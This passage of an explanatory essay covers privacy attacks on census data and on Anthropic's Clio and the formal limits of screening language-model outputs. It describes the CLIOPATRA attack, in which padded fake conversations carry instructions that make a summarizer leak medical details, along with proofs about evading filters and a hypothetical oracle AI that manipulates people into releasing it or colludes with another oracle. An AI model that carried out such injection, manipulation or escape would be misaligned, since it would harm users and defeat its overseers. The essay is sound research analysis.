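The Bureau's internal attack led it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. To test the change, Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data and repeated the attack. In the most exposed group, the number of correct identifications fell from 2.30 million to 147,000. Only 21.8% of attempts were right, about the same as guessing at random in proportion to each block's makeup.

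More swapping did not work nearly as well. When the researchers moved half of all housing units to another location, the attacker was still right in 77.9% of attempts on that group. They concluded that the alternatives to the 2020 system would either fail to protect people or do too much damage to the data states use to draw voting districts.

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned what it called "noise infusion" in new statistical products. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differentially private noise. The ban therefore rules out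 the main protections used in both the 2010 and 2020 censuses.

The preferred remaining method is *coarsening*, which means giving less detail, for example by grouping ages or rounding numbers. The only other is suppression, or withholding figures, which the order allows only as a last resort. The Bureau says the change responds to concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and trustworthy. It also acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data it publishes, especially about small areas and groups.

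Opponents of the order doubt that the Bureau can preserve both confidentiality and detail. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, argue that the order moves the Bureau back toward the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had previously called insufficient. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that Bureau officials conceded in August 2026 that the order would prevent them from publishing some data.

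Coarsening can prevent reconstruction if it removes enough information, but the 2010 experiment suggests that modest cuts may achieve little. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of their 34 sets of tables, the number of people whose records they could prove they had reconstructed exactly fell only from 97 million to 83 million. Those two sets covered race in detail, and leaving out different ones might have had a larger effect. Attackers can also work out some suppressed figures by subtracting published figures from published totals.

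The U.S. Census Bureau has not yet decided how it will protect the 2030 census. It was still writing its guidelines in August 2026 and plans to release a demonstration dataset for public comment in mid-2027. The order does not affect data already published, so the 2010 tables remain available to anyone who wants to repeat the attack.

### Clio

The third case concerns conversations instead of tables. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its AI assistant, Claude, without staff reading their chats. A small language model, instructed to leave out identifying details, writes a short description of each conversation. Software groups similar descriptions and discards any group below a minimum size, such as 50. A larger model then writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each remaining group. Finally, another model audits the summaries for privacy, rating each from 1 to 5, and Clio removes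 those rated 1 or 2. Anthropic's internal tests found "undetectable levels" of privacy violations.

The minimum group size is the query-set-size rule of the 1970s applied to conversations, and padding can defeat it, as it did in tracker attacks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) padded a group with fake conversations that resembled the one they wanted to expose. If the minimum is 50, a group of 49 fakes and one real conversation is permitted. The fakes also contained instructions that led the summarizing model to include medical details.

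The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real chats from a public collection. They invented 100 medical conversations and attacked each in turn. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom and had a list of possible diseases. For comparison, a language model given the same facts without Clio's output guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. With Clio's output, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models, and in 81% when it ran on Qwen, a family of open models.

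These rates include guesses, because the attacker fell back on the language model's answer when the summaries revealed no disease. When the summaries did reveal one, the attacker was always right, and so knew which diagnoses to trust. Someone who reconstructs a census block with only one solution has a similar advantage.

The failure began at the first layer, where the Claude model that wrote the descriptions had instructions to remove identifying information but included the patient's age in 22% of them, gender in 53% and disease in 49%.

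Annamalai and colleagues gave the model auditor 205 summaries from which they had extracted a disease. It rated none of them unacceptable and gave more than half the top score of 5. Its justifications were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender were common facts, and that the symptoms were generic. Each point was reasonable by itself, but the details together were enough to pick out one patient. A size rule that examines each query separately makes the same mistake. Using a stronger model as the auditor made no difference.

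### Comparing Clio with a differentially private system

Google researchers had built an alternative called Urania. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and bases each summary on keywords selected through noisy counts. Annamalai and colleagues tested both systems against an attacker who knew five symptoms and searched the summaries for matching text. A guess from the symptoms alone was right 50% of the time.

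| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 63% | 53% | 47% |
| LLaMA | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen | 93% | 83% | 48% |

At ε = 25, Urania reduced the attacker's success to slightly below guessing. Its noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in a summary, which misled the attacker. At ε = 50, Urania still leaked a great deal when it ran on Qwen models.

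The result is better evidence of this attack's limits than of the strength of Urania's formal guarantee. An ε of 25 allows one conversation to make an output about 72 billion times as likely, and Dwork and colleagues recommend keeping ε to around 1 at most. A better attack might therefore succeed. Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who discusses an illness in several chats has less protection. Even at these weak privacy settings, Urania's summaries were less useful than Clio's; for instance, they covered fewer topics. One of the three *CLIOPATRA* researchers, Peter Kairouz, had also worked on Urania.

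In *Research highlight*, Desfontaines considers the comparison consistent with experience elsewhere, where differential privacy often makes real attacks less successful even when ε is too large for the guarantee to mean much. This may be because an attack that depends on a single record still has to detect that record through the noise, whatever the theoretical worst case. This experience gives an operator a practical reason to add noise but no figure for the remaining risk.

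### Anthropic's reply and the question of scale

Annamalai and colleagues told Clio's developers about the attack before publishing. The developers commented on how feasible it would be in practice and acknowledged the general risk. They were exploring better filters for sensitive details in both the conversation descriptions and the final summaries, and tighter limits on who can use Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough. In another version of the attack, they replaced most mentions of age and gender with a number that only the attacker would recognize. This version worked about as well and would give a filter fewer obvious details to find.

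It is less clear whether the attack would work on the real Clio. Anthropic designed the system to analyze up to millions of conversations at once, and the attack weakens as that number grows, because the fake conversations are less likely to be grouped with their target. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the success rate fell from 63% among 1,000 chats to 54% among 10,000 and 52% among 100,000, compared with 50% for guessing. In the largest test, the attacker still extracted the disease from two of the target conversations.

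The attacker must also see the summaries, so an outsider would need help from an employee if Anthropic keeps them internal. Clio may analyze only a sample of conversations, which could leave out the target or some of the fakes. The researchers answer that an attacker can submit extra fakes and wait for a favorable sample, and that a privacy system should protect every user, including the unlucky few. That is a fair standard for a system that promises privacy by design, but a 39% success rate in a test of 1,000 chats is still not an estimate of the danger to a Claude user.

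### What a successful attack measures

Aircloak, the Census Bureau and Anthropic each combined several protections, judged the result safe enough to use, and later learned of an attack that defeated it. They still needed to work out what an attacker could infer from everything released. Each protection dealt with a danger its designers had foreseen. For example, when Anthropic analyzed Clio, it considered identifying details that survived redaction, but Desfontaines notes that it missed the possibility that someone could insert conversations.

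Testing does not solve this problem if the testers use the wrong attack. Before *CLIOPATRA*, the Urania researchers tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in Clio's data and mostly failed, even though they assumed an attacker who knew every other conversation. A reader might have taken that failure as evidence that Clio was safe. Desfontaines contrasts this with cryptography, where experts do not take a new protocol seriously until its designers have specified what an attacker can do and analyzed its security against that attacker.

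But a successful attack doesn't show how often people suffer harm. Researchers staged all three attacks with test data or under controlled conditions, and found no criminals using the same methods. Published attacks are also a biased sample, since a team that fails to break a system has less to publish. To estimate how often harm occurs, an operator would need to know how many people have a motive, the necessary background facts and access to the answers. For Clio, restricting access may be the strongest protection. Desfontaines accepts that Anthropic might not need differential privacy as long as it keeps the summaries internal and controls who sees them. He objects that Anthropic presented the design as private in itself, which could lead someone to use it where the summaries are public.

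## From 2023: formal limits on screening the questions put to a language model

The language model that audited Clio's summaries had to judge what a text would reveal to a reader, a broader task than a database auditor's, which is to work out what follows from a set of numerical answers. From 2023, researchers began to prove limits on how well any program can screen text by its meaning, and to measure how much information a language model's harmless-looking answers reveal.

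*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule a screen might enforce. A *syntactic* rule, such as a ban on certain words, concerns the form of a text, and a computer can check it exactly. A *semantic* rule, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud, concerns the meaning. Many existing screens enforce semantic rules by having another language model read the text.

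### Judging what a program will do

Language models write programs, so a screen may have to decide whether a program a user requested would do something forbidden when run. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. An engineer could then take any program *Q* and write a new one that runs *Q* in isolation and, if *Q* ever finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program does something forbidden exactly when *Q* finishes, so anyone with the checker could also find out whether any given program finishes.

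Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on its own text and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. This program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong.

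Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what a program does, rather than how its text is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Such questions are *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm answers them correctly for every program. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no screen can reliably recognize every program with forbidden behavior. This obstacle is more basic than the coNP-hardness of auditing yes-or-no records, because an auditor with unlimited time could try every possible set of records.

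Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that anyone who watches a harmful program for long enough will see it break the rule, but no procedure can clear every safe program. One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled when he wrote in November 2026.

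### How much undecidability matters in practice

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and language models produce texts of limited length. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about AI models themselves. If engineers build a model so that it always halts, its alignment becomes decidable, although it may still be misaligned.

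Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect screen exists exactly when the rule for which texts are forbidden is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, any screen that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If texts have a maximum length, a perfect screen always exists, because it could in principle hold a list of the finitely many forbidden texts. But for an undecidable rule, no general method can produce the right list for every maximum length.

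A screen that makes infinitely many errors may still err on only a tiny share of what people ask for. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, a screen can block every forbidden text and block permitted ones as rarely as the operator likes, by passing only a long finite list of common harmless texts. The guarantee doesn't cover people who search for the screen's mistakes, since their questions don't follow the usual pattern.

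Pérez-Acle's results support the same conclusion. If a rule covers only a program's first million steps, a checker can run the program for a million steps and see what happens. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The hard cases arise mainly when somebody constructs them, though, and they were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs.

Limiting what a system may do can also make its rules easier to enforce. Amer and colleagues prove that if a monitor sees each action of a running program and can stop it, the monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of actions. It only has to recognize the next action, without predicting anything. This helps little with an oracle AI, because its only action is to deliver text and the monitor would have to judge the text itself.

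Glukhov and colleagues also proved a theorem that does hold for texts of limited length. They count a text as forbidden if its reader can decode it into a forbidden text, and assume that the model can write in any code. If the screen isn't given the reader's codes, any harmless sentence might stand for a forbidden one, so the screen must forbid either everything or nothing.

This doesn't contradict the existence of a perfect screen for short texts, because Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, regardless of who reads them. The theorem's proof also makes the implausible assumption that the reader can have any code, including a codebook that pairs "The weather is fine" with a complete set of forbidden instructions. A reader who had that codebook would already have the instructions. Codes that follow a short rule are a more realistic problem, but they pair up far fewer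 texts, so the all-or-nothing conclusion doesn't follow from them alone.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden conclusions

All these results treat each text separately. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harm that comes from combining answers, a problem statistical databases had faced from the start. Researchers have already assembled harmful knowledge from answers that each passed a screen.

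The paper separates two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* tries to reach a forbidden conclusion from the model's answers. This attacker can succeed without receiving a forbidden output, so even a screen that blocked every such output could fail to stop it.

Glukhov and colleagues measure an inferential adversary's success by how far the answers raise the adversary's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If that belief is *p* before the answers and *p*′ after them, the *impermissible information leakage* is

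*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A user whose belief rises from 25% to certainty gains 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The factor *p*′ gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.9 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03, although both are ninefold. The auditors of 2005 limited the ratio between the two beliefs, so they would have treated these cases alike.

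A forbidden question may have many correct answers, and the model may reply in many ways, so the *expected* leakage is summed over all the forbidden answers and averaged over the possible replies. Confidence in other answers doesn't count, so a user's certainty about a recipe that doesn't work adds nothing to the leakage.

### A limit on each answer

Glukhov and colleagues call a screen an *information censorship mechanism* if it keeps the expected leakage from any one answer to at most ε. This ε limits the average gain in forbidden knowledge, so it is a different quantity from the ε of differential privacy. They proved that the leakage from *k* questions is at most

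*k*ε + a dependence term

The first part resembles differential privacy's simple sum of the privacy losses from separate answers. The dependence term measures how well someone who already knew the forbidden answer could predict each reply from the earlier ones. It is zero if the replies are either fully determined or independent of each other once the forbidden answer is fixed.

The employer's counts of 417 and 418 illustrate why the bound needs the dependence term. Someone who knew the new recruit's diagnosis could predict the second count exactly from the first, so the term is large, and the bound allows for the full disclosure that comes from subtracting one count from the other. A small ε for each answer therefore doesn't prevent differencing.

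The paper describes one mechanism that meets the limit. It passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a harmless reply, such as an empty one. To keep the expected leakage within ε, the operator divides ε by the most that any single answer could leak:

*t* = ε / (worst-case leakage of one answer)

If the result is more than 1, the operator can answer every question.

Suppose an operator allows a total of 1 bit over 100 questions, and the dependence term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.01 bits on average. If the worst answer would settle a forbidden question with four equally likely options, it leaks 2 bits, so *t* is 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. The operator therefore answers one question in 200 on average, and someone who asks 100 questions will most likely get no answers.

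Unlike the refusals that revealed salaries, these empty replies reveal nothing, because they are equally likely for every question. But honest users receive them as often as attackers do. Glukhov and colleagues proved that if empty replies are worthless, the service keeps exactly a fraction *t* of its usefulness, which is 0.5% in this example. An operator could apply the mechanism only to risky questions, but would then need a way to identify them, which is the original screening problem.

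The limit also controls only the average. A user who asks the same forbidden question 100 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one real answer, and needs only one. The inventors of differential privacy had rejected this kind of "lottery".

### Does every safe mechanism cost so much?

A crude mechanism that can't tell one question from another can answer only one in 200 within the limit. Glukhov and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to every mechanism with the same limit. An honest user can learn no more from a reply than the sum of ε, the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for somebody who already knew the forbidden answer, and what the reply reveals about permitted conclusions.

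If a doctor treating a poisoning needs exactly the fact that a poisoner needs, knowing the forbidden answer would leave nothing uncertain about the doctor's question, so the bound lets the doctor learn little more than the poisoner may. If the honest question is about gardening, knowing the forbidden answer hardly helps with it, so the bound allows a full reply. The unavoidable loss therefore falls on knowledge that has both good and bad uses. The total loss depends on what share of people's questions call for such knowledge, which the theorem can't determine.

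Experiments suggest that current models don't manage the trade-off between usefulness and leakage well, even in simple cases. In *SNEAK* (2026), models wrote messages meant to let an ally identify a secret without letting an outsider infer it. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the outsider, and no model consistently achieved both high usefulness and low leakage.

### What the leakage bound takes for granted

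The bound for *k* questions is for a list fixed in advance, but people choose questions after reading earlier answers. Whether that matters depends on the guarantee. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) gives a counterexample for a relaxed form of differential privacy, in which a mechanism receives a secret bit and then a second input, and gives a random reply to each. If the second input is fixed beforehand, changing the secret bit shifts the probability of any set of replies by at most 9 percentage points. If an attacker chooses the second input after seeing the first reply, the shift can reach 9.9 points. The difference is small, but it shows that a proof for fixed questions doesn't automatically extend to adaptive ones.

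The operator must also specify what users might believe at the start. If some users initially give the correct answer a probability of 1% instead of 25%, an answer that makes them certain leaks 6.6 bits, and the operator in the example could answer only about one question in 660. Users may also have auxiliary information that the operator never considered.

*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) addresses a similar gap by splitting the leakage into two parts. One part comes from connections represented in the system, and the system can limit it. The rest comes from connections that aren't represented, and the operator has to bound it by some other argument or report it as a risk. Separating the two is more honest than giving a single figure, though it doesn't reduce the unknown part.

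Finally, the operator needs a list of forbidden questions and their correct answers. Leakage about anything not on the list counts as zero, just as the logical censors of the 1980s and 1990s protected only the secrets someone had listed. Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. Their more general example of a forbidden set is all text that contains working malware, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can recognize all its members.

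Users who pool their answers create a further difficulty, because *k* has to include all of their questions. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies this for services in which a model looks up documents before replying. It gives a limit on what colluding accounts can learn together, and a way for an outsider to verify that limit without seeing the documents. The method relies on an estimate of how many accounts are colluding.

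### Filters that are weaker than the model

A screen can also fail because it has too little time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues studied this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), using a cryptographic tool called a *time-lock puzzle*. The sender can create the puzzle quickly, but nobody else can read the message inside without doing a set amount of computation, and using more computers at once doesn't speed it up. Candidate designs have existed since 1996, but their security rests on the unproven belief that certain calculations have no shortcut.

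Ball and colleagues prove that if such puzzles exist, then for any source of widely varied innocent prompts there is a second source, which produces harmful prompts, and a language model that acts on them, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Roughly, the model has enough time to uncover what a prompt contains and the filter doesn't. They consider a faster filter realistic because an operator whose filter was as powerful as the model could use the filter instead, and would then need a way to trust the filter.

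They have a separate theorem about filters that read the model's answers. It assumes that the harm in an answer depends on its effects in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem more generally, notes that harm depends on the answer alone, while the filter also receives the prompt and still fails.

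The theorems prove that hard-to-filter models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They mention a flaw in Ethereum programs that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Such cases are a good reason not to promise that a filter will work for every model. They don't support the broader conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe, because an operator needs a filter for one particular model, which may be much easier to screen.

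The theorem about prompts doesn't cover a filter that has as much computing time as the model, or an operator who inspects the model's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. It also doesn't apply to a system that accepts only a short list of approved questions, because it requires a wide variety of innocent prompts. But giving the filter more time helps only if the model isn't cooperating with the attacker. Ball and colleagues show, under a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles, that no efficient filter can recognize the harmful prompts if the model and the attacker share a secret key.

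Ball and colleagues apply their results to a proposal close to oracle AI. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals, and could also check the plans of other systems. Ball and colleagues object that even a stronger checker might miss dangerous outputs. They add that if a Scientist AI is trustworthy enough to escape this problem, it is unclear why it would need a checker. However, an operator who is fairly sure but not certain that a system is trustworthy would still have a reason to want one.

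### What ordinary answers give away

Screening usually checks an answer's stated content for forbidden material, but an answer can also carry information in ways no reader would notice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied secrets in a model's *context*, the text it works from while replying. A personal assistant's context may include passwords and health records.

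They define leakage by a guessing game:

1. A referee chooses a model and a context, which the attacker doesn't see.
2. The attacker sends *k* permitted prompts and reads the replies.
3. The attacker guesses whether some statement about the context is true, for example that the user is pregnant.

The model leaks if the attacker can guess the secret better than chance. Before the game, the attacker may practice on the same model with their own contexts to learn how its replies change with the secret. Guessing a longer secret reduces to a series of such guesses.

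In tests from April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret and then gave them ordinary tasks. All eight refused when asked for the number directly. A trained program used the replies to the ordinary tasks to recover every two-digit number held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 times. For eight-digit numbers, the program recovered at best 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance. There was no measurable leakage from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more.

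The probable cause is that models avoid the number they are protecting. Suppose a model would normally choose evenly among 100 two-digit numbers but never writes the secret one. After it has written 1,000 numbers, the secret is missing, and the chance that even one other number is also missing is less than half a percent. When the researchers put several numbers in the context, they could recover only the protected one. Stronger instructions could make the secret easier to recover. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from 5%, no better than chance, under a one-line instruction to 64% under a long and emphatic policy.

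Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked more, but this mostly reflects the difference between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Among the leaky models, the pattern was unclear. Early database auditors similarly leaked information through their refusals, but a language model can leak without refusing because its choice of harmless words depends on the secret.

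The evidence for secrets in ordinary language is weaker. Fairoze and colleagues tried to infer from Claude Opus 4.6's replies to routine tasks which of 15 personal facts were in its context. Their trained program detected 64% of the facts that were present but also reported 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked for explicit mentions detected 8% and falsely reported 2%. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained program detected 14%. The facts all came from a single user profile.

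The number experiments also favored the attacker, who knew which model was replying and how long the secret was. The figures are the best results across many kinds of prompt. Requests for numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing.

Small leaks still matter if an attacker can ask many questions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) consider an attacker trying to find one of *K* equally likely secrets with an error rate of at most *e*. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, they show that if each answer leaks *I* bits and the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, the attacker needs at least ((1 − *e*) log₂ *K* − 1)/*I* questions. For a four-digit number, a 10% error rate and a leak of 0.1 bits per answer, the minimum is about 110 questions, and halving the leak doubles it.

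A filter that checks the wording of replies can't stop information from leaking in other ways. Fairoze and colleagues argue that the probability of each reply would need to stay about the same whatever the secret was. Differential privacy has a similar requirement for when one person's record changes. If the secret is a short number, training could make the model write it as often as any other value. If the secret is in ordinary language, nobody can list all the phrases it might affect, and the researchers do not know how to train a model to meet that standard.

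## What the database results imply for an oracle's question screen

The database researchers did not write about oracles, so applying their results to a question screen is an argument by analogy, except where a named author makes the connection. The analogy is strongest for the weakness of judging questions one at a time. Answers about making a poison can combine just as the employer's two counts did. Glukhov and colleagues draw this conclusion about language models directly.

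A screen therefore needs a history of earlier answers to all askers, so that they cannot defeat the screen by cooperating. But a simulatable auditor decides only from what the asker already knows, and an asker does not know what strangers have asked. For example, a screen might refuse an engineer's ordinary question about the spring in a certain lock because a rival asked about the lock's other parts last week. The engineer could then infer that somebody has been studying that lock. The operator could prevent this by publishing the history, but that would expose everybody's questions.

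### When a refusal answers the question

Refusals can also reveal the oracle's answer. Suppose the operator wants to keep burglars from learning about flaws in locks. Someone submits a lock design and asks whether it has a flaw. If the screen releases the oracle's answer when it is "no" and refuses when it is "yes", anyone who knows this rule can infer from a refusal that the design has a flaw.

The asker can then find the flaw. If the lock has 64 parts and exactly one is flawed, the asker first asks whether the flaw is in parts 1 to 32. A refusal means it is, and a "no" means it is in parts 33 to 64. Six questions, each halving the remaining parts, identify the flawed one, although the screen never releases a "yes".

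A screen that decides from the question and past answers alone avoids the leak by refusing every question of this kind, even when the lock is sound. If 95 of 100 designs are sound, this screen refuses all 100 owners, while one that also looks at the answer refuses only five.

Refusals reveal a much smaller share of a long secret than of a short one. If the only possible replies are "no" and a refusal, each question yields at most one bit. If a procedure takes 10,000 bits to specify, someone who knew nothing about it would need at least 10,000 such questions to learn it. The leak matters most when the dangerous fact is short, such as whether a flaw exists or a method works.

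Government agencies have a standard reply for such cases, which is to "neither confirm nor deny" that they hold the information. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a public authority must normally tell a requester whether it holds the information, even if it may withhold the contents. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, explains the exceptions in *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*. In one case, a man asked the Department for Work and Pensions about surveillance he said it had carried out on him. The department confirmed that it held some information but refused to release it. A tribunal said the department should have neither confirmed nor denied this, because the confirmation itself disclosed personal information about him.

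The reply works only if authorities also give it when they hold nothing. Otherwise, as another tribunal said, it would amount to admitting that the information exists. The ICO also tells authorities that handle sensitive subjects to use it consistently, since a requester who knows that someone else received a plain denial can infer from not getting one that the information exists. The Greater London Authority will not say whether it holds information about an official car for the mayor, because either answer could help an attacker. The Commissioner accepted that the public had some interest in knowing but judged the mayor's safety more important.

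The refusing censors of logical databases work the same way. An agency can decide in advance to give every request about the mayor's travel the same reply, but an oracle's screen has to recognize which freely worded questions belong together, and an asker may phrase them so that the screen misses the connection.

### Screening before or after the oracle answers

An operator can screen the question before the oracle works on it or screen the answer before releasing it. If the operator screens the question, a refusal cannot depend on the answer, because no answer exists yet. Nobody has to store a dangerous answer or read a manipulative one. However, the screen will pass innocent-looking questions that have dangerous answers and refuse alarming questions that have harmless ones.

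Screening the answer corrects both mistakes, but refusals can leak information, as they did with the lock. The screener also has to read the answer before the asker does. If the oracle can manipulate people, a human screener is as exposed as the asker, and a screening program may have weaknesses that a capable oracle could find. Screening the question as well doesn't remove the leak from refused answers. Giving both kinds of refusal the same wording disguises the leak only while askers can't predict whether a question will pass the question screen.

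In 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI moved toward judging answers. According to the model's system card, deciding whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent works badly for subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety rules allow, an approach it calls safe-completions. In its tests, this made GPT-5 safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on requests with both good and bad uses.

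Partial answers can leak information in the same way as refusals. If a model discussed sound locks in detail and became vague about flawed ones, its vagueness would reveal that a lock was flawed. To prevent this, the operator would have to set the level of detail from the question alone, which gives up some of the advantage of looking at the answer.

### Secrets that nobody can list

The audit expert for salaries had one column for each record and could check every column. An oracle's operator has no such table, because nobody can list every dangerous conclusion that a person might draw from chemistry or engineering. Also, no algebra combines paragraphs the way row operations combine sums.

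The hardness results still set a minimum difficulty for a perfect screen. An oracle with access to patient records could answer the same counts as a hospital database, so a screen that handled every question perfectly would also have to solve the auditing problem for yes-or-no records. The reconstruction theorems apply to that oracle too, but not to general knowledge, because there is no fixed set of records to reconstruct from the answers. For a question about chemistry, the first difficulty is that nobody has defined exactly what the screen should compute.

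The asker's auxiliary information is also much harder to bound. A salary auditor can add an extra row for a fact that users already know, but a question screen can't account for everything an asker has read, tried in a workshop or heard from another AI system. Someone whose procedure is complete except for a choice among four temperatures needs only two bits, and the question they ask to get them may look like any student's.

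Differential privacy's guarantee holds no matter what the asker already knows, but it limits only the effect of individual records, and dangerous knowledge is usually a general fact that many sources support. Suppose an operator trains an oracle with a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each document, and 200 of the documents describe the same dangerous procedure. The limit for all 200 together is ε = 20, so including them could make an answer up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely. The oracle could therefore teach everyone the procedure without breaking the guarantee, just as a smoker's insurer could learn about the risks of smoking from a differentially private medical study.

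The guarantee would mean more for a fact that appears in only one document, such as an unpublished laboratory notebook. Even then, a capable oracle might work out the fact from textbooks, which the guarantee does not cover.

An operator could instead apply the definition to two versions of the world, one where the lock has a flaw and one where it doesn't, and require the oracle to give nearly the same answers in both. This would hide the flaw from burglars, but it would also stop the oracle from telling the manufacturer what to repair. The leakage bounds for language models have the same problem with any fact that has both good and bad uses.

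Noise that hardly matters in a large count could make a drug dose or a line of code useless or dangerous. False answers, which some logical databases use to protect secrets, would also undermine trust in an oracle, because a user who discovered one could not tell whether the screen or the oracle was responsible.

### When the oracle has a reason to choose its words

Database methods assume that the machine has no goals that depend on what happens after it answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead model an oracle that picks whichever output brings it the most reward. In their model, at least one possible output would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the most reward, so the oracle chooses that output.

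An audit of what the asker learns might not detect manipulation by the oracle. The output might contain no forbidden fact and reveal nothing about anybody. It could be true advice, chosen from many true statements because of what the asker would do after hearing it. An audit's success at detecting disclosure is therefore no evidence that it can detect manipulation.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because a forecast can make itself come true, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the opposite, a warning that turns out to be false because they acted on it.

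Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer *o* to a question about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the true value of *F* and gives a reward that is higher the closer *o* was, for example −(*F* − *o*)².
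3. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its prediction, so it can gain nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of *F* if nobody sees the prediction. If asked whether a bank will fail, it would estimate the chance of failure without the panic that its forecast might cause.

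The drawback is that people read the forecast before they act, which can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the network correctly predicted that a company would otherwise have earned 6, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions but not when they were public.

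The automatic process must also be able to check the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Nobody may then put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. To enforce that rule, the screen would need a record of past questions, as a database auditor does, though for a different purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

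### Restricting the form of the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a list of answers that the operator believes are safe. The list might contain just "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one the operator thinks could be dangerous.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operator trusts any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different messages, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply 5 bits, but the operator has judged only the 32 short messages safe, not the 1,024 combinations. If the operator can't check either half separately, the oracles could collude by each giving half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the second question only after the operator has verified the first answer and settled its reward. They also require that an oracle care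 only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several replies. They draw the lesson about combinations themselves, though in their case the machine assembles the pieces rather than a person.

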